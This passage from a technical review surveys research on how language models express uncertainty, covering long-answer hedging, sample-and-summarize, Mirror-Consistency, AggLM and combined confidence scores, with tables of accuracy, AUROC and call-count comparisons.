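The study trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 20 samples per question, applying the loss only to the statement of uncertainty, and tested it on held-out questions from each training dataset. Among the half of answers with the lowest stated uncertainty, 65 percent were correct on TriviaQA, compared with 57 percent for the best method from outside the study. The figures were 57 and 46 percent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and 74 percent for both methods on the math problems. The paper reports low calibration errors, but its Brier score must measure how far the stated uncertainty is from the sampling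 target, which is faithfulness rather than calibration. One version stated zero uncertainty for every math answer and still scored 0.083, although at least a third of its answers were wrong.

Shi and colleagues don't report accuracy before and after training. They say they evaluated all methods on the same pool of answers, but the MMLU-Pro results make this hard to believe. Among the most confident 80 percent of answers, 41 percent were correct with SAGE's target and 16 percent with the uncorrected embedding entropy. If the answers were identical, the least confident 20 percent would all have to be wrong with SAGE's target and all correct with the uncorrected entropy. More likely, the trained models differed in accuracy, and some of SAGE's lead on this dataset probably doesn't come from better uncertainty estimates.

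### Long answers

A model may write a biography containing ten facts and be sure of only seven. One hedge for the whole text wouldn't show which facts are doubtful, so the model has to express uncertainty about each claim separately. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out that most existing measures do not apply directly to claims within a longer text. Agreement among ten sampled biographies isn't enough to judge a claim, because nine of them may omit it without contradicting it.

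Two methods from 2024 trained models to hedge individual claims. Linguistic Calibration, by Band and colleagues, had a language model summarize several sampled texts, then combined finetuning on the summaries with reinforcement learning so that phrases such as "I am 70% sure" would match how often the claims were correct. LoGU used finetuning to teach models to express uncertainty, then preference training to teach them which claims to express it about. Such methods are hard to compare when the models can mention different facts.

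*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by listing in each question the facts that the answer must cover, such as a film's director and release date. Each of the roughly 4,000 questions is about a person, company, film, astronomical object or disease. Every fact also has its own short question, which the researchers ask the model five times. They count the fact as known if at least one answer is correct. A good long answer states the known facts correctly and expresses uncertainty about the rest.

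Ten models did very poorly at this, even when told to express uncertainty. None flagged more than 6 percent of the facts it didn't know in long answers. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on long answers with LoGU's approach, on short answers with a similar approach, and on a mixture of both. They used UNCLE only for testing.

| Llama 3 8B, long answers | Unknown facts flagged | Known facts stated correctly | All facts handled properly | Correct among facts stated without a hedge |
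|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.1% | 81.6% | 50.7% | 58.0% |
| Trained on short answers | 13.4% | 73.7% | 50.5% | 56.7% |
| Trained on a mixture | 34.2% | 65.7% | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| Trained on long answers | 40.7% | 57.6% | 51.1% | 51.5% |

After training on long answers, the model flagged many more unknown facts but lost almost as much on known ones, so the overall share barely changed. Worse, the accuracy of the claims it left unhedged fell by 6.5 points (last column), although hedging the doubtful ones should have raised it. Mistral 7B did somewhat better, with the overall share rising from 46.9 to 52.0 percent.

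UNCLE's definition of a known fact makes the models look worse than they are, because it requires only one correct answer in five. A model that gets a fact right 20 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of meeting that bar, so UNCLE usually penalizes it for hedging even though its samples would justify the hedge. With a target based on agreement, hedging would be the correct response. Nobody has yet shown that such a target works as well for claims in long texts as it does for short answers, and Eikema and colleagues list long texts among the settings where FUT is still untested.

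### What a written comparison adds and costs

The FUT model was asked who directed the film *Two of Us* and answered that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. The hedge clearly warns the user but gives them only Elsley's name to check. Other samples from the same model named Roger Michell and Penny Marshall. A rationale listing these names would show that the model was guessing among unrelated directors, and the user could look up each one. It might also show that the uncertainty was about which film the question meant, which a hedge on the director's name can't convey.

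In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to insert a fixed marker, something between a score and a rationale, into its reasoning wherever a step seemed unreliable. The reward depends on correctness instead of agreement. A correct answer scores 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scores −2 without it and 0 with it. The marker therefore raises the expected reward when the chance of being right is below about 57 percent. Across six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38 to 59 percent. Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 28.5 percent, probably in large part because the share of responses with a proper final answer line rose from 59 to nearly 100 percent. The marker shows a user which step is doubtful but offers no alternative to it.

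Each addition also brings new ways to be wrong and makes errors harder to measure. Researchers can measure the error in a hedge by subtracting one number from another, but for a rationale they need a judge model or a metric like SelfReflect. An invented alternative can send the user to check something that was never in doubt. A well-trained hedge or score is usually enough for deciding whether to trust an answer or look it up, and it is much safer. A written comparison is worth the added risk when the user has to decide what to look up, provided its alternatives are real.

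Models can learn to give hedges and scores even though Qwen3 8B failed to learn full summaries of its samples, because summaries require far more information. Choosing among nine hedges conveys at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, while naming one of a thousand plausible directors takes about 10 bits. A model can also choose a suitable hedge from how obscure the question looks. That may be why 200 training questions were enough to improve Qwen3's hedging on another dataset, whereas it learned little from 10,000 summaries that it could use elsewhere. None of these studies checked whether a model's hedges fit its own samples better than another model's, so general knowledge about which questions are hard could explain much of their success.

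FUT suggests that models learn somewhat more than that. When asked repeatedly who directed the film *Anything Else*, one trained model rated Woody Allen "quite likely", "very likely" or "certain", but rated another name "almost impossible". The question was the same each time, so its difficulty cannot explain the difference. The other name may simply have looked odd, though. If a model can judge its own answers one at a time, it could also attach a hedge to each entry in a short list, such as "Vienna, likely; Budapest, unlikely". That would give the user names to check without a free-form explanation, and researchers could compare every entry with the samples using the same subtraction as FUT.

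## Is it better to compare chains at the time of answering?

A model that draws several samples before it replies can compare them to find where they disagree, instead of predicting this from the question alone. Methods such as SaySelf draw multiple samples only during training, and then get each report from a single response. Sampling again for every question takes more compute, but the report describes answers the model has just given, and the approach also works with models that users cannot finetune.

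### Summarizing fresh samples

Sample-and-summarize is the simplest version. The model answers the question ten or twenty times, the software pastes these answers into a new prompt, and the same model summarizes which answers occurred and how likely each one is. *SelfReflect* tested it on the 16 instruction-tuned models that had failed to describe their answers without help. The scores below are for Qwen2.5 72B (lower is better), while the times and lengths cover all the models.

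| | Plain answer | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Ten samples | Twenty samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfReflect score | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Generation time (seconds) | 1.56 | 1.59 | 2.48 | 3.65 | 4.50 |
| Length (characters) | 105 | 195 | 303 | 175 | 219 |

With ten samples, 14 of the 16 models beat their own plain answers. The exceptions were the two smallest, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, which may be too weak to summarize ten answers well. On the questions that people also summarized, Qwen2.5 72B scored 88 and the people scored 90, so better writing would add little by this metric.

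Models trained to reason at length also improved. Qwen3 8B went from 103 to 90 with ten samples. The same model had gained at most 2 points on new questions when it was finetuned on summaries with its reasoning switched off.

Ten samples still miss some of the answers a model can give. An answer that the model gives 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of not appearing among ten samples, and a 12 percent chance of not appearing among twenty. Going from ten samples to twenty raised Qwen2.5 72B's score by only 1 point, presumably because the answers added by the extra samples are rare.

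The times measure how long a user waits, not how much computing the method needs. Eleven responses took only 2.3 times as long as one, which is possible only if the ten samples ran in parallel. The method needs closer to eleven times as much computing as a plain answer.

The summaries also mentioned the correct answer more often. On Natural Questions, a model judge found it in 76.0 percent of the sample-and-summarize texts and 71.3 percent of the plain answers. This 4.7-point difference does not show a gain in accuracy, because a text can get credit by listing several possible answers. If ten samples split between Vienna, Budapest and Prague, a summary that lists all three gets credit whichever city is right. Listing more cities could raise the score further without making the summary more useful. A user who needs one city still has to choose, and choosing the most frequent answer gives the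 same result as self-consistency.

### Reflecting on minority answers

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mirror-Consistency*, tried to use disagreement to improve the answer itself. Their method works with prompts alone:

1. The model answers the question once, and this becomes the current majority answer.
2. The model answers again, with a checklist of earlier warnings in its prompt. The checklist starts out empty.
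3. If the new answer differs from the current majority, the model compares the two responses, looks for the cause of the discrepancy, and adds a suggestion to the checklist.
4. The software recounts the votes and returns to step 2.

If the model answers "Vienna" and then "Budapest", for example, the checklist might include verifying who directed the film. Ten answers require up to nine comparisons, so the researchers compared the method with self-consistency using 20 samples, which takes about as much computation. They tested GPT-3.5, Qwen-turbo and two Llama 3 models on four reasoning datasets. Mirror-Consistency was more accurate in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, tied in two and less accurate in three, with an average gain of 0.75 points.

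The calibration tests covered two models and two sets of math word problems. In both methods, confidence is the share of answers that agree with the majority.

| | Accuracy, 20 samples | Accuracy, Mirror-Consistency | ECE, 20 samples | ECE, Mirror-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 85.4% | 86.7% | 0.081 | 0.039 |
| GPT-3.5, SVAMP | 84.5% | 86.1% | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Qwen-turbo, GSM8K | 77.9% | 79.7% | 0.154 | 0.102 |
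| Qwen-turbo, SVAMP | 79.1% | 83.0% | 0.196 | 0.103 |

Part of this improvement may have come simply from the answers differing more. If Qwen-turbo's error on SVAMP was all overconfidence, the average agreement among its answers would have fallen from 98.7 to 93.3 percent. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.4, at which answers seldom differ, and anything that made them differ more would have reduced such overconfidence. Raising the temperature would do this without any reflection, but they kept it fixed throughout.

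The resulting agreement is also not faithful in the sense used so far. Most of the ten answers come from prompts with a growing checklist, so their frequencies measure how well an answer survives repeated challenges, not how the model answers the plain question. Surviving those challenges may still predict correctness.

Each answer depends on the one before, so the calls cannot run in parallel. Letting attempts influence one another can also reduce accuracy. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three reasoning models on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems. All three did better with a majority vote over independent attempts than with a series of attempts that each had the earlier ones in view. This doesn't refute Mirror-Consistency, which passes on only a checklist and still takes a vote at the end, but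 Mirror-Consistency's own tests used older models that didn't reason at length.

### Training a model to compare solutions

Majority voting often misses a correct answer that is among the sampled solutions. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3 1.7B to generate eight solutions to each AIME 2025 problem. The correct answer was among the eight 61.4 percent of the time, but the majority vote was right only 45.9 percent of the time. A model that compares the solutions could recover some of the difference.

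The method, AggLM, draws eight solutions independently and puts them all into one prompt, with a warning that any, all or none may be correct. A second copy of Qwen3 1.7B reviews them and writes a final solution. Reinforcement learning trains this copy with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows accuracy on four competition sets of 30 problems each, averaged over 16 groups of eight solutions per problem.

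| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Majority vote of eight | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Comparison without training | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Comparison with training | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Correct answer among the eight | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Training the second model mattered more than letting it compare chains. Without training, it did worse than a simple vote on both AIME sets, but after training it beat voting by 2.8 to 5.4 points. The trained model also beat voting by 0.8 to 8.4 points on solutions from the stronger Qwen3 8B. The individual gains are uncertain because each set has only 30 problems, so even 8.4 points is about two and a half problems, but all of the gains were positive.

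The gains were largest when the most frequent answer had few votes. When most of the eight solutions agreed, comparing them did no better than counting votes. The choice of training examples also mattered. Training only on groups where the majority answer was wrong gave 64.2 percent on AIME 2024, hardly more than no training, while a mixture with some easy groups gave 70.7 percent.

Comparing solutions used fewer tokens than sampling more of them. On AIME 2025, a solution took about 10,600 tokens and a comparison about 3,200, so eight solutions and a comparison took roughly 88,000. Sixteen solutions would take 170,000, and voting among sixteen was still less accurate than comparing eight on three of the four sets. These figures exclude the second model's prompt. That prompt holds at most 16,384 tokens, too few for eight full responses, so the model must be comparing the finished solutions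 without the long reasoning behind them.

Zhao and colleagues also trained one model both to solve problems and to compare solutions. It compared almost as well as the specialized model. But when it solved problems without other samples to look at, it did no better overall than a model trained on the same problems without any comparing. It scored 38.9 percent on AIME 2025, against 37.2 percent for the other model, and slightly lower than that model on the other three sets. The researchers leave transferring the skill to single solutions for future work.

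AggLM's final text leaves out the disagreement it resolves. In one published example, all eight solutions were wrong, and the model worked out the right answer, 510, by itself. Its reasoning mentions other solutions' answers of 15, 28 and 508 and repeatedly expresses uncertainty, but the final text presents 510 without any sign of doubt. The reasoning also rejects one solution because its area, 478√3, supposedly isn't of the form a√b, although it is. The reward does not prevent a comparison from reaching the right answer for a bad reason.

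Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to read five solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and give a final answer. It averaged 56.1 percent on five math datasets, against 49.7 percent for majority voting. Untrained models again did worse than the vote, scoring 28.7 percent with 3 billion parameters and 43.8 percent with 7 billion.

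Their error analysis indicates that the training mainly teaches the model to pick the right candidate. Between 88 and 100 percent of the correct final answers, depending on the dataset, were copies of a correct candidate. When the researchers inspected the rest, they found that in most cases one of the five solutions already contained the correct answer, but the software had failed to extract it.

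The model did not need to write a comparison to pick an answer. During training, the text before the answer shrank until it often only repeated the instructions, and a version that skipped this text lost little accuracy. A model trained to resolve disagreements may therefore not explain them, because explanations tend to disappear when a short answer earns the same reward.

Qi and colleagues also tested their model outside mathematics, without further training. It improved slightly on two science and general knowledge tests and very little on TruthfulQA. A reader can check a calculation by following its steps, but when three samples answer a factual question with three different names, they rarely contain anything that shows which is right. Aggregation is therefore less promising for factual questions like the ones used to train SaySelf.

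### Two samples and a stated confidence

A user who wants a warning, and not a better answer, may need only one extra sample. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. The models stated a confidence with every answer, and the researchers combined it with agreement:

combined score = ½ × (share of samples with the chosen answer) + ½ × (average confidence stated in those samples).

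| AUROC | Stated confidence, one sample | Stated confidence, two samples | Agreement, two samples | Combined, two samples | Combined, eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with agreement across two samples raised the AUROC over a single sample by 12.9 points in mathematics and 6.4 points in each of the other areas. In every area, this combination also beat stated confidence alone and agreement alone with eight samples. Agreement was the weaker signal, whereas Lyu and colleagues had earlier found that it outperformed GPT-4's stated percentages.

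One small task accounts for much of the average gain in mathematics. The average covers three tasks. On the smallest, a set of 60 AIME problems, the AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.895, and the starting value had a standard deviation of 0.076. The other two tasks, with more than 1,300 problems each, gained 6.8 and 9.0 points, which is much closer to the gain in the other areas. The evidence that the method works especially well in mathematics is therefore weaker than the averages suggest.

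With two samples, agreement can take only the values 1 and 0.5, which leaves most questions tied. The combined score uses stated confidence to order the questions within each group, which helps explain why the combination works. A pair that agrees still ranks above a pair that disagrees unless the disagreeing pair's stated confidence is more than 50 points higher. The exact weights should therefore matter little, and Del and colleagues found that almost any mixture did about equally well.

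The second sample does not make the answer more accurate on average, because the method picks one at random when the two disagree. The combined score is also not a probability. If the two answers differ and the chosen one had 100 percent confidence, the score is 0.75, but a random pick between two conflicting answers can be right at most half the time. The score is useful for deciding which answers to check, but someone would have to rescale it on questions with known answers before showing it to users as a percentage.

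### Exploring alternatives within one chain

A long reasoning chain can mention several candidate answers, so it might serve the same purpose as several samples. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this on 270 questions with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They set a budget of reasoning tokens and added "Wait" to make the model continue whenever it would have stopped early. For comparison, they sampled ten short answers without reasoning, grouped them by meaning, and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the groups. The table compares the two methods at similar numbers of tokens.

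| | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, factual | AUROC, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Entropy of ten short answers | 218 | 37% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy but made the stated confidence nearly as informative as ten samples. On math, the samples were much better at flagging wrong answers, but the single chain was right more than twice as often (56 against 25 percent). The two AUROC values were therefore measured on different sets of answers, and a user would usually prefer a correct answer to a reliable warning about a wrong one.

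The model remained overconfident. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, it was right on up to 63 percent of the questions, but it stated about 95 percent confidence in its correct answers and 80 percent in its wrong ones. Its average confidence was about 89 percent, 26 points higher than its accuracy.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty and must first write out the alternatives. As support, they had a second model, GPT-4o mini, read only the chain and predict the final answer. At 3,400 tokens, the spread of its predictions had an AUROC of 0.841, close to the 0.851 of the first model's own stated confidence. But the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.57, so they often ranked questions differently. The instructions for listing the candidates also required adding the correct answer, which may have helped GPT-4o mini on questions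 the first model got wrong.

Training results also count against the conclusion. *Rewarding Doubt* made the stated confidence of Llama 3 8B highly informative without a long exploration. The model therefore had information about its likely errors, whether from its own state or from the type of question. An untrained model's failure to report such information doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

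A chain is also a poor record of the answer distribution, because a model can consider answers that it would not give. In one published example, the question is which town has the Fitzwilliam Museum. The model considers London and Oxford in its chain, rejects both, and settles on Cambridge with 95 percent confidence. London and Oxford might never appear among its sampled answers. This may be one reason that most larger models in *SelfReflect* wrote less faithful summaries when they reasoned first.

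### Counting the calls

One can compare the two methods by counting model calls, meaning complete responses from any model. Before its first use, SaySelf needs about 9.1 million calls to generate nine million samples and up to 90,000 GPT-4 summaries. After that, it takes one call per question. Sample-and-summarize needs no calls in advance but takes eleven per question, so SaySelf uses fewer calls in total after about 909,000 questions.

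| Method | Calls before use | Calls per question | Total for 100,000 questions | Total for 10 million questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0 | 1 | 0.1 million | 10 million |
| ConfTuner | 2,000 | 1 | 0.1 million | 10 million |
| SaySelf | 9.1 million | 1 | 9.2 million | 19.1 million |
| Two samples with stated confidence | 0 | 2 | 0.2 million | 20 million |
| Sample-and-summarize, ten samples | 0 | 11 | 1.1 million | 110 million |
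| Mirror-Consistency, ten answers | 0 | up to 19 | up to 1.9 million | up to 190 million |
| AggLM, eight solutions | 5.1 million | 9 | 6.0 million | 95.1 million |

These totals exclude parameter updates and the responses generated during reinforcement learning. They also count every call equally, although a short factual answer may take 15 tokens and a solution to a competition problem 10,000. AggLM is the only method here that requires extra computation both before and during use. Its preparation could take far fewer calls, about 640,000, because training on 16 solutions per problem instead of 128 worked almost as well.

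The case for training beforehand depends on what the report has to contain. If it only needs a confidence score, ConfTuner requires just 2,000 calls, so training is cheaper than drawing even one extra sample per question once the model has answered 2,000 questions. If it needs to describe the alternatives, a service with millions of users can afford SaySelf's preparation, but the money is wasted if the resulting rationales name the wrong alternatives. Sample-and-summarize costs more per question, but there is much better evidence that its summaries fit the samples.

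A trained model also goes out of date. A new version of Mistral 7B would need new samples and summaries. If developers replace a model before it has answered 909,000 questions, sampling at the time of answering requires fewer calls. Sampling at that point also adapts when someone changes the prompt or adds documents to it, because the model generates the samples from the updated prompt.

The two approaches can work together. A model trained to state its confidence could answer every question once, and only when that confidence was low would the software draw ten samples and use one more call to summarize them. If this happened on 30 percent of questions, the average would be 1 + 0.3 × 11 = 4.3 calls per question instead of 11. Users would get a list of alternatives for low-confidence answers, but the software would not recheck wrong answers given with high confidence.
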